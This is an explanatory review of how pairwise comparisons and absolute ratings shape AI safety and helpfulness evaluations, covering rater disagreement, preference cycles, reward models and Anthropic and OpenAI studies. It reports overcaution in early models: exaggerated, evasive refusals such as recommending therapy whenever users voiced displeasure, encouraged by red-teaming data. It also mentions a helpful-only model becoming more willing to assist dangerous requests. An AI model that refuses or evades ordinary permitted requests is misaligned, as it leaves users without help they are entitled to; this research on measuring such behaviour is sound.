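As in the threshold model, a rater's overall strictness does not affect comparisons because it applies equally to both answers. But raters can also disagree about what makes an answer good, and a pairwise format does not remove that disagreement. The table shows an example with three imaginary raters who score the acetaminophen answers.

| Rater | Bounded answer | Full answer | Choice |
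|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, puts safety first | 5 | 3 | Bounded |
| Strict, puts safety first | 4 | 2 | Bounded |
| Puts complete information first | 3 | 5 | Full |

Of the two raters who put safety first, one scores both answers a point higher than the other does, but they choose the same answer. The rater who puts complete information first has the same average score as the more lenient of these two but chooses the other answer. Comparing the raters' averages would therefore reveal the difference in leniency, which doesn't affect the choice, but not the disagreement about which answer is better.

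Pairwise judgments would probably remove some of the gap between the psychiatrists, since A's ratings were about half a point higher than C's across all eight qualities, but they would not remove the dispute over boundaries. If one answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and the other recommended seeing a therapist without such a reminder, C would probably choose the first and A the second. The psychiatrists made no pairwise comparisons, so we do not know how often they would have disagreed.

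Removing differences in strictness also discards information. C objected that almost every answer lacked a proper reminder. If neither answer in a pair had one, C would have to choose on some other basis, and the objection would not appear in the data.

### Experts who used the scale differently

The best direct measurements of how raters use a rating scale come from a study of art, not safety. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on composition, color and three other qualities, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared pairs of them.

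The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the categories, because each panel saw different paintings. But the experts had all studied reference paintings for each point on the scale and could look at them again while rating.

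The experts' rankings of the paintings agreed more when the researchers derived them from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. However, each expert compared a painting with about 24 others on each quality but rated it only once, so the rankings from comparisons rested on far more judgments. The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7.

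The advantage of pairwise choices was smaller for individual judgments. All five experts made the same choice on 42% of pairs but gave the same score to only 6% of paintings. This comparison favors choices, because matching on a 5-point scale is harder than matching on a win, a loss or a tie. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs. The converted ratings were unanimous on 29% of pairs, and their kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the real choices. Agreement was still higher for the real choices in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

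Experts still differed in how they used the response options when judging pairs. One never called a tie, while another called one for about a quarter of pairs. Every expert picked the painting labeled A more than half the time, and one picked it 70% of the time. This could be a bias toward one side of the screen or a result of how the researchers ordered the paintings.

### Repeating a choice three days later

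People don't always repeat their own choices either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past questions and rated one much better, slightly better, or about the same as the other. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

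| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 58.6% is a little further above chance than it looks, because participants could also call a tie the second time. The sample is small enough that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six even if strong and slight preferences were equally stable. The pattern is plausible, but ten people's judgments of personalized answers can't show how stable choices about safety are.

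The researchers then developed and tested their reward model using only the 291 pairs with strong preferences. This probably made the data cleaner, but it also removed the close calls, where data on what people want would help a model most.

The painting experts were more consistent. Each repeated 30 comparisons within the same phase of the work, with at least ten others in between, and gave the same response 78% to 93% of the time. They may have remembered some of their earlier choices, and many of the pairs were probably easier.

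Neither study reports a comparable figure for ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which people gave identical exchanges very different scores, but do not report how many identical exchanges got similar scores. So there is no good evidence here on whether people repeat their choices more reliably than their ratings.

### What makes ratings more consistent

Describing the points on a scale can help if the descriptions refer to specific behavior. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians judged each conversation using a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined whether the chatbot's behavior counted as best practice,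 suboptimal or potentially harmful on each of five dimensions.

Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for all the psychiatrists' ratings together. The form may explain much of the difference, but Bentley and colleagues also used fewer categories and whole conversations, and the chatbots' performance varied widely, which makes agreement easier. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, yet in 28% of their disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

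The form also already had a rule on the question that divided the psychiatrists. Under that rule, a chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI is suboptimal but has a low potential for harm. Raters A and C could both have applied the rule even if they disagreed with it. The higher agreement therefore shows that clinicians can follow the form, but it doesn't show whether the rule about reminders is right.

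Practice on shared examples, known as calibration, has a mixed record. The psychiatrists practiced together and the art experts had reference paintings, yet raters within each group still used the scale very differently. The clinicians in the suicide study trained on examples too. After every 30 conversations, the researchers checked their agreement and gave them feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first set and 0.77 by the end. The study had no comparison group without these checks, so their effect is unknown.

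Repeated items can reveal raters who are inconsistent over time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeats, with 20 or more other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would catch people who answer at random, but not someone like Rater C, who applied an unusual standard consistently.

Researchers can also adjust ratings afterward with the statistical models of rater strictness described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss such models but do not test one. The painting study gives a rough idea of what they could achieve. Converting an expert's ratings into choices removes the effects of strictness and of a tendency to give extreme scores, but the converted ratings still agreed less than the real choices did. No correction can recover distinctions that a rater never made, such as any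 differences among the 332 of 360 answers to which C gave the same score.

Another option is to use comparisons for the ranking and a few ratings to fix the scale. Zhao and colleagues chose up to six paintings in each group whose scores the experts largely agreed on, and used them as anchors to place the comparison results on the 1-to-5 scale. Scores from two statistical methods differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. Both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement does not show that the anchors' scores were right. For AI safety, experts would first have to agree on the scores of a few answers at each level, including some close to the safety threshold.

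When raters disagree about what good care is, Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping their ratings separate instead of averaging them. Averaging the boundary scores of psychiatrists A and C gives about 3, a rating that C almost never gave and that reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Under their proposal, experts would state their approach before they start rating, and developers would see how answers score under each approach.

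## When pairwise choices form cycles

Raters who disagree, or who switch between standards, can make pairwise choices that no ranking fits, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers call this cycle an intransitivity. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent one, because it gives each answer a single score and scores always have an order. An Elo ranking for helpfulness or harmlessness may therefore hide a cycle. Ordinary inconsistency can produce the same pattern, so it is hard to know how often people really choose this way.

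### Weak and strong transitivity

People do not always repeat their choices, so researchers define transitivity in terms of win rates. If A beats B more than half the time, and B beats C more than half the time, then transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C more than half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

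A cycle violates both conditions. The earlier example, in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, violates only the strong one. The Bradley-Terry model implies both conditions.

Strong transitivity matters because many leaderboards rank models by their win rate against one baseline model. When it holds, the better of two models does at least as well against any third, so every baseline gives the same order. It fails in the example, where B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C only 60%. With C as the baseline, B ranks above A even though A usually beats B.

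### One rater who chooses in a circle

A single rater with a simple rule can produce a cycle. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

A could be the refusal to the acetaminophen question, B the bounded answer and C the full one. The rater picks the safer answer if the safety scores differ by more than 1, and otherwise picks the more helpful one. B beats A and C beats B, because in each case the winner is more helpful and only 1 point less safe. But C is 2 points less safe than A, so A beats C, even though the rater accepted each 1-point loss separately.

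If the rater judges each pair equally often, every answer wins half its comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, although the rule determines every choice. If the rater compares A with C a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fit puts C about 770 Elo points ahead of A, even though A beats C every time. If the rater compares A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit puts A about 430 points ahead.

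Absolute overall ratings cannot show the cycle, because they place all the answers on one scale. A rater who adds the two qualities gives all three answers a 4, and a rater who gives helpfulness more weight rates C highest. Separate ratings of safety and helpfulness would reproduce the table but would not show the rule the rater uses to choose.

### Three consistent raters and a circular majority

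A group's pairwise choices can also form a cycle even when no member's choices do. The next table shows how three raters might rank the acetaminophen answers.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts safety first | Refusal | Bounded | Full |
| Wants usable but limited information | Bounded | Full | Refusal |
| Dislikes partial answers | Full | Refusal | Bounded |

Two of the three raters prefer the refusal to the bounded answer, two prefer the bounded answer to the full one, and two prefer the full answer to the refusal. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number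 of answers grows, assuming that raters draw their rankings at random from a distribution in which every ranking is possible. Because of this assumption, the result does not show how often real raters produce cycles.

The cycle in the table depends on the rater who dislikes partial answers. If nobody ranks the bounded answer last, anyone who prefers the refusal to it must rank the full answer last. So if a majority prefers the refusal to the bounded answer, the same majority also prefers the refusal to the full answer, which breaks the cycle. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction. Raters who differ only in how much caution they want should therefore not produce cycles among these three answers.

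Combining results across prompts can produce cycles, just as combining judgments across raters can. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the AI systems. Three models with different strengths could then beat each other in a cycle across many prompts, even if all raters agreed on the best answer to each prompt.

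The single rater's cycle comes from switching between safety and helpfulness, so asking about each quality separately would remove it. Adding raters who follow the same rule would not. The majority's cycle comes from pooling people who want different things, and separate questions may not remove it, because people can disagree about safety alone. Evaluators need to record who made each choice and then decide how to weigh the competing views. If each rater scores all the answers, evaluators can also find a majority cycle by counting, for each pair, how many raters score one answer above the other. Mean ratings would hide the cycle.

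Win rates sometimes distinguish the two cases. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. If all raters are consistent, the three win rates around the cycle therefore add up to no more than 200%. They add up to exactly 200% for the group in the table and to 300% for the single rater. A total above 200% means that some raters' own choices were cyclic, unless it is due to sampling error. A total of 200% or less could have either cause.

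### Do individuals really choose in cycles?

Noise alone can also produce a cycle. Suppose a rater ranks three answers consistently but picks the better one in each pair only 80% of the time. The three choices then form a cycle 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who chooses at random. Shown the same pair twice, such a rater would make the same choice 68% of the time, about as often as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. A cycle in one set of three choices is therefore weak evidence of a cyclic preference, so researchers need people to judge the same pairs many times.

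In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used gambles to test the same kind of rule as the one in the safety example. He arranged the gambles so that neighboring ones differed slightly in their odds, and the one with worse odds had a larger prize. He expected people to ignore small differences in odds and take the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when comparing the two gambles at the ends. Tversky selected eight of 18 students because they leaned toward this pattern in a preliminary session, and most of the eight showed it over repeated choices. The experiment suggests that some people choose in cycles when options are arranged this way, but it cannot show how common this is.

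Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged even that conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They pointed out that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Someone who ranks safety first on Monday, limited information first on Tuesday and complete information first on Wednesday could alone reproduce the majority cycle. They reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with people switching between ordinary rankings. For three options, their approach leads to the 200% limit.

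Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* acknowledges the disagreement about how common violations of transitivity are but still regards intransitivity as a recurring finding. A developer who only wants to predict choices has less need to know whether a cycle comes from a stable circular preference or from a rater who switches rankings, since switching can also produce win rates that no set of scores fits. The difference matters more to anyone deciding what the rater wants.

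### Votes on models and rankings by designers

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) tested seven datasets for transitivity, covering text, search, images and video. Five were sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, the largest source of human choices between AI outputs. Strong transitivity failed in all seven datasets, and weak transitivity failed in four, including an older set of Arena votes on text. But every dataset had one model that beat each of the others more than half the time, so the cycles never affected first place.

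Some of the cycles may be noise. Among the Arena's image generators, model B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time, and C beat B 51% of the time. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 votes on one pair. For the older text votes, Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair of models, so some of the win rates could be based on very few votes. They wanted to check whether one model beats all the others, which does not require ranking closely matched models.

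Even a real cycle in Arena votes would not show that individuals have cyclic preferences. The win rates pool different people and different prompts, and the three rates for the image generators add up to only 155%. The votes also record overall preference, so they do not show whether people disagreed about safety or something else.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether cycles were more or less common than chance would predict. Two panels of five professional designers compared every pair of four AI-generated images on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The majority's choices contained a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected if five people ranked the images at random. The rate was significantly below 21% for four criteria, and the difference could have been due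 to chance for the other five.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common ranking rather than belonging to factions with different tastes. The low cycle rates suggest some shared taste, but they don't rule out factions. If three designers had one ranking and two had the reverse, the three would win every vote and there would be no cycle. The designers also split 3 to 2 on nearly half of all pairs, so changing a single vote could often create or remove a cycle.

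None of the 3,600 individual sets of choices contained a cycle. This may not show that people are consistent, because the designers kept choosing until "their ranking was settled", which could have removed any cycles. They also judged one criterion at a time, so they had less reason to switch between qualities than raters who weigh safety against helpfulness.

### Cycles that researchers built

Several papers on AI training treat cyclic human preferences as established and demonstrate their methods on cyclic data, but the researchers constructed those cycles themselves. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated answers on honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. They looked for sets of three answers that formed a cycle when the criterion changed between pairs. For example, A might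 beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty.

No rater made these choices, and each rating on its own puts the answers in a consistent order. The four datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, can test whether a model can represent a cycle. The new model predicted all of the choices correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model was right 50% to 63% of the time. No model that gives each answer one score could do much better, because it can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle.

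Zhang and colleagues also give two examples meant to show that cycles can occur while the criteria stay the same. In one, three answers, A, B and C, describe an arts center in Mississippi. They suggest that some evaluators might prefer A to B for its accuracy, others B to C for discussing the right institution, and others C to A for its thoroughness. These are guesses about different people, so at most they describe a cycle in majority preferences. The four ratings add up to 17 points for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which ranks the answers without a cycle.

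*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its method partly on synthetic cycles built from UltraFeedback. The results on those cycles show what the method can learn but aren't evidence of what people prefer.

Nobody appears to have directly measured how often people's helpfulness and safety choices between AI answers form cycles. Many preference datasets cannot be used to measure this, because a cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, several annotators compare answers from two models. A suitable study would ask each person to compare all three pairs of three answers separately for helpfulness, for harmlessness and overall. If people switch between qualities, as in the worked example, cycles should be more common in the overall choices than in those about helpfulness or harmlessness alone.

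### AI judges and the choice of baseline

Researchers have measured cycles more directly in AI judges, which can compare every pair cheaply. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two older OpenAI models to judge answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.

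Much of this came from the order in which the judges saw the answers. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one verdict when the researchers swapped the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where order made no difference, so order was not the only cause. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles may also arise because a language model mixes several consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues gave a similar explanation for people.

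The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts. With 20 models and a balanced answer order, they found no cycles between models. But the choice of baseline still changed the rankings. Only four of the 20 models kept the same rank with every baseline, and on average, two baselines gave the same rank to 61% of models. Random error among closely matched models may explain some of these changes. A leaderboard can therefore depend on the baseline even without cycles, as we would expect when weak transitivity holds but strong transitivity does not.

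### Ranking models without a single baseline

One way to handle cycles is a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to such a tournament and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena. With both methods adjusted for answer length, the round robin's rank correlation with the Arena was 0.964, compared with 0.950 for the usual method of comparing every model with a single baseline. The gain is small, and a full round robin among 20 models requires 190 pairings. A smaller tournament that matched each new model with opponents of similar strength performed almost as well.

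A round robin prevents one unusual opponent from deciding the ranking, but it does not remove cycles, and the mix of opponents still matters. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. A developer could therefore change the rating gaps between rival models by entering many versions of one model.

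Another response is to report how much of the data a ranking leaves out. Singh and Davidov split the strengths of preference into a linear part, which fits a ranking, and a cyclic part, which does not. We can illustrate this for three answers with d, the logarithm of the odds of winning. The cyclic part of each comparison is

c = [d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A)] / 3

Subtracting c from each term in the brackets leaves the linear part. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the terms sum to zero, so c is zero. In a pure cycle where all three preferences are equally strong, every term equals c, so the linear part is zero and all three answers tie.

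For the win rates of 80%, 80% and 60%, the terms are 1.39, 1.39 and −0.41, so c is 0.79. The linear part puts A about 207 Elo points ahead of C. This is close to the earlier Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons, but far more than A's 60% win rate against C implies. Reporting c alongside the scores would show readers that the scores do not reproduce A's results against C.

A large set of models has far more possible cycles than ranks. With 20 models, the linear part has 19 independent numbers and the cyclic part has 171, so it is easy to mistake noise for cycles. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the smallest set of cycles that explains the data.

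### Training models on cyclic preferences

Developers can also replace the reward model's single score with something that can represent a cycle. In the general preference model that Zhang and colleagues propose, each answer gets a list of numbers. In the simplest version, answer i gets two, x(i) and y(i), and the strength of preference for i over j is

s(i, j) = x(i) × y(j) − y(i) × x(j)

A logistic curve turns s into a probability. If we treat each answer's two numbers as coordinates (x, y) and place three answers evenly around a circle, each answer beats the next by the same amount. If y is the same for every answer, s depends only on the difference between the x values, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

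This model did better than a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 with a small base model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with a larger one. On the safety questions, both versions scored 0.4 points lower than the Bradley-Terry models. Separate pairs cannot form a cycle, so the gains are not evidence of cyclic preferences. The model may have improved only because the extra numbers made it more flexible.

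A model built for cycles can also fail to represent a clear winner. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list length, some cycles make it impossible to represent another answer that beats every member. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so that one answer can beat all the others while those others still form a cycle. On a newer version of the benchmark, this improved accuracy by 1.23 points with a small base model.

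Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, goes further by dropping the reward score. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to win these comparisons against any opponent. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that this equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats all the others by a majority. Their result assumes that training does not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, though in practice it usually does.

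*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an advantage of Nash learning when raters have different values. The ratio used here divides the best possible average satisfaction by the average that a method achieves, so lower is better. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and are nearly free of noise, the worst-case ratio for Nash learning is at most about half that for ordinary reward training. This result does not guarantee safety, because average satisfaction treats a dangerous answer like any other answer that raters dislike.

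For example, in both the single-rater and the three-rater acetaminophen cycles, the Nash solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. One user in three then receives the toxic amounts by body weight. The same split may be a fair compromise between opinions about style, but developers who consider it unacceptable here need an absolute judgment to exclude the full answer first. Only the refusal and the bounded answer would then remain, and two answers cannot form a cycle.

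## How format shapes the tradeoffs that developers report

Developers rarely design evaluations to compare formats, but several of their best-known results combine pairwise comparisons with absolute ratings. Some evaluations measured harm both ways, and others used ratings for safety and comparisons for helpfulness. The criterion or the instructions usually changed along with the format, so we have to examine each evaluation closely to see how the format affected the results.

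### How red-teaming data favored evasion

In the first Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness and harmlessness data in almost the same way. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behavior (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The less harmful reply then counted as the better one in training.

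Naming the worse reply in a pair gives the same information as naming the better one, but the conversation always continued from the worse reply. The data therefore contained few examples of conversations that began with a harmful request and went well. According to Bai and colleagues, models learned what to avoid but not how to give a sophisticated reply, such as one explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. They call this skill "hostage negotiation".

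When workers compared two replies, a refusal could easily be chosen as the less harmful one, as in the acetaminophen example. If they had labeled each reply separately, they could have called both the refusal and the bounded answer harmless. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with only the weakest preferences but weighted the rest equally, so a modest preference for a refusal over a careful explanation counted as much as a strong objection to a plan for a bank robbery.

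Many early models in the project gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They also planned to have workers pick the best reply in future, though in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply.

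### Why one model improved on one measure and declined on the other

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues penalized evasion only when crowdworkers compared finished models. The helpful-and-harmless model was still trained on the older data, which rewarded evasive answers that these comparisons then penalized. This mismatch may explain why the model's harmlessness Elo fell late in training while its absolute harmfulness score improved. The table shows how the two measures differed.

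| | Harmlessness Elo | Absolute harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Choice between two models' replies | Score from 0 to 4 |
| Source of the judgment | Crowdworkers | A model trained to predict red-teamers' ratings |
| Prompts | Written by workers as they chatted | 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 replies to each |
| Rule about evasion | Prefer the less evasive of two harmless replies | None reported |

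The results for the paper's other models suggest that the conflict between the two measures came from evasion rather than from a general difference between choices and ratings. A model trained only to be helpful got worse on both harmlessness Elo and the absolute score, and Bai and colleagues think it became more willing to help with dangerous requests. The models trained with AI feedback on harmlessness were almost never evasive and did well on both measures. The measures conflicted only for the model that Bai and colleagues suspected of becoming more evasive.

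An example shows how much the rule for judging evasive replies could matter. Suppose an early version of a model answers 100 red-team prompts with 60 thoughtful replies, 20 evasive ones and 20 harmful ones. A later version gives 15 thoughtful replies, 80 evasive ones and 5 harmful ones. Workers compare randomly paired replies from the two versions. They always prefer a harmless reply to a harmful one and choose at random between two replies of the same kind. The table shows the later version's results under three rules for choosing between a thoughtful reply and an evasive one.

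| Thoughtful against evasive | Later version's win rate | Later version's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful wins | 35% | −108 |
| Coin toss | 57.5% | +53 |
| Evasive wins | 80% | +241 |

The later version gives a quarter as many harmful replies in every row, but it loses most comparisons under the first rule. It wins most of them when there is no rule about evasion. In this example, the decline would therefore come from the instruction rather than from switching from labels to comparisons.

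Format still matters because comparisons can require raters to choose between two harmless replies, which safe/unsafe labels never do. If such pairs are common, the rule for judging them can affect the Elo score more than the rate of harmful replies does. But a rating scale can also penalize evasion. If raters gave thoughtful replies a harmfulness of 0, evasive ones 1 and harmful ones 4, both versions would average 1.0. With any larger penalty for evasion, the later version would look worse in the ratings too.

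The instruction is therefore the most likely cause of the decline that Bai and colleagues observed, as they suggest, but other differences could have contributed. The workers who wrote their own prompts may have found weaknesses that the 64 fixed prompts did not expose. The model that predicted the absolute scores may also have learned to associate any short refusal with a failed attack. Bai and colleagues warn that workers may have used the 0-to-4 scale differently, but this is unlikely to have created a trend, because the same model scored every version.

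A larger concern is that the absolute ratings came from people judging the success of their own attacks. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, changed the instructions for red-teamers partway through data collection, suggesting open questions about sensitive topics instead of profanity. Their statistical model implies that this change roughly doubled the odds that red-teamers would call a chatbot's reply unacceptable, but raised the odds that a later rater would do so by only about 20%. Red-teamers' ratings may thus depend on what researchers tell them to try, as well as on what the chatbot writes.

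### The same conflict in a second Anthropic study

A later Anthropic study found the same conflict between measures. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models on AI feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". One version, whose reward model had no helpfulness data, became evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting human experts and offered to discuss another topic.

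In comparisons made halfway through training, crowdworkers judged this version to be as harmless as a model trained on a longer list of principles. By the end of training, its harmlessness Elo had fallen, but it appeared to be the least harmful of the study's three models on the predicted 0-to-4 scale. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to punish evasion, and conclude that the two measures capture different notions of harmfulness.

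This strengthens the evidence linking the conflict to evasion, but it does not separate the effect of the format from that of the instruction, because the study used the same instruction and the same kind of predicted score. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by repeating the comparisons without the rule about evasion, or by asking people to rate the replies with that rule in place.

Kundu and colleagues also gave their Elo scale a meaningful zero. For 65 questions about behavior such as seeking power, they set zero at the score of the reply "I can't help you with that." A positive score therefore means that the reward model used as the judge scored the answer above a refusal. Human evaluators could also compare answers with a refusal, although an answer they prefer may still be unsafe.

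### OpenAI's evaluation of safe completions

OpenAI treated evasion differently in its 2025 evaluation of safe-completion training, its alternative to training models to refuse. Yuan and colleagues judged safety only by the risk of enabling harm, so a bare refusal could get the top safety rating and lose points only for helpfulness. Under Anthropic's instruction, the same refusal would lose harmlessness points to an equally harmless but less evasive answer. The same model could therefore appear in different places on the two companies' tradeoff curves, even with the same prompts and raters.

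The evaluation used 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior from real ChatGPT traffic. The prompts were benign, malicious, or dual-use, meaning the information could serve either purpose. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers. The answers appeared in random order, and reviewers did not know which model had written which. They rated each answer's safety from 0 to 3, chose the more helpful and the better-balanced answer, and explained their choices in writing. OpenAI did not show them its safety policy, so they applied their own standards.

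Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in safety training. The production pair was GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, and the older o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. The production models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

| Measure | Controlled: safe-completion | Controlled: refusal-trained | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 |
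|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2 or 3 for safety | 90% | 87% | 90% | 85% |
| Mean safety rating | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Chosen as more helpful | 53% | 30% | 56% | 32% |

The difference in mean safety was statistically significant for both pairs. The test probably overstated the certainty, because it treated all ratings as independent even though several people rated each answer. But even if the true standard errors were twice as large, the difference would be more than four standard errors for the production pair and about two and a half for the controlled pair.

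Reviewers also favored the safe-completion model on balance in both pairs. This supports the claim that the new method produced better answers overall, but it does not show how much safety reviewers would give up for more help. A model that is both safer and more helpful should win on balance however people weigh the two qualities. Cases in which a reviewer gave one answer a higher safety rating but chose the other as more helpful are more informative. Because each reviewer judged safety, helpfulness, and balance, OpenAI could count how often reviewers preferred the safer answer on balance in those cases.

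### What the safe/unsafe split hides

GPT-5 Thinking's 5-point lead over o3 in safety and its 24-point lead in helpfulness come from different formats. We can make them more comparable by considering how often only one answer in a pair counted as safe. Because GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 5 percentage points higher, it must have given the only safe answer 5 percentage points more often than o3 did.

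We do not know how often both answers were unsafe. If they never were, GPT-5 Thinking gave the only safe answer in 15% of pairs and o3 did in 10%, so GPT-5 Thinking won 60% of the pairs whose safety labels differed. Its share would be higher if some pairs had two unsafe answers. On helpfulness, it won 64% of the pairs that were not ties, so its lead was about as strong on safety as on helpfulness once ties are excluded. The safety lead looks small mainly because the safety labels differed in at most a quarter of pairs, while reviewers chose a more helpful answer in 88%. For the controlled pair, the same shares are at least 57% for safety and 64% for helpfulness.

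This does not mean that the gains in safety and helpfulness were equally important. A tie on the safety labels is correct if the two answers are equally safe, but it may hide a difference between a 2 and a 3, or between a 0 and a 1.

Splitting ratings only at the safety threshold hid some large differences. GPT-5 Thinking had half as many ratings of 0 (clearly unsafe) as o3, but its share of ratings below the threshold was only a third lower. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training cut ratings of 0 by a third and all ratings below the threshold by about a quarter. The two-way split therefore understates the improvement if clearly unsafe answers matter more than borderline ones.

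A two-way split can even reverse the order of two models. When Xu and colleagues tested chatbots on 180 hostile conversations, raters called 59.4% of GPT-2's replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% for Facebook's BlenderBot. But they also thought most people would consider 16.7% of GPT-2's replies unsafe, compared with 12.2% of BlenderBot's. Each gap is only eight conversations and could be due to chance. Still, GPT-2 would rank above BlenderBot if an evaluator reported only the acceptable share, and below it if the evaluator reported only the worst category.

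### Did seeing both answers change the safety ratings?

An answer may look safer next to one that fully complies and riskier next to a refusal. Seeing both answers could therefore have led OpenAI's reviewers to favor either model, depending on how often o3 complied or refused.

The side-by-side display is unlikely to be the only reason that people rated GPT-5 Thinking as safer, although it may have changed the size of the gap. OpenAI's AI graders also favored GPT-5 Thinking on safety when they scored each answer on its own, using the company's safety policy. They graded answers to about 9,000 prompts, which also covered topics such as hate speech and private data. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, 10 points higher on malicious ones, and somewhat higher on benign ones.

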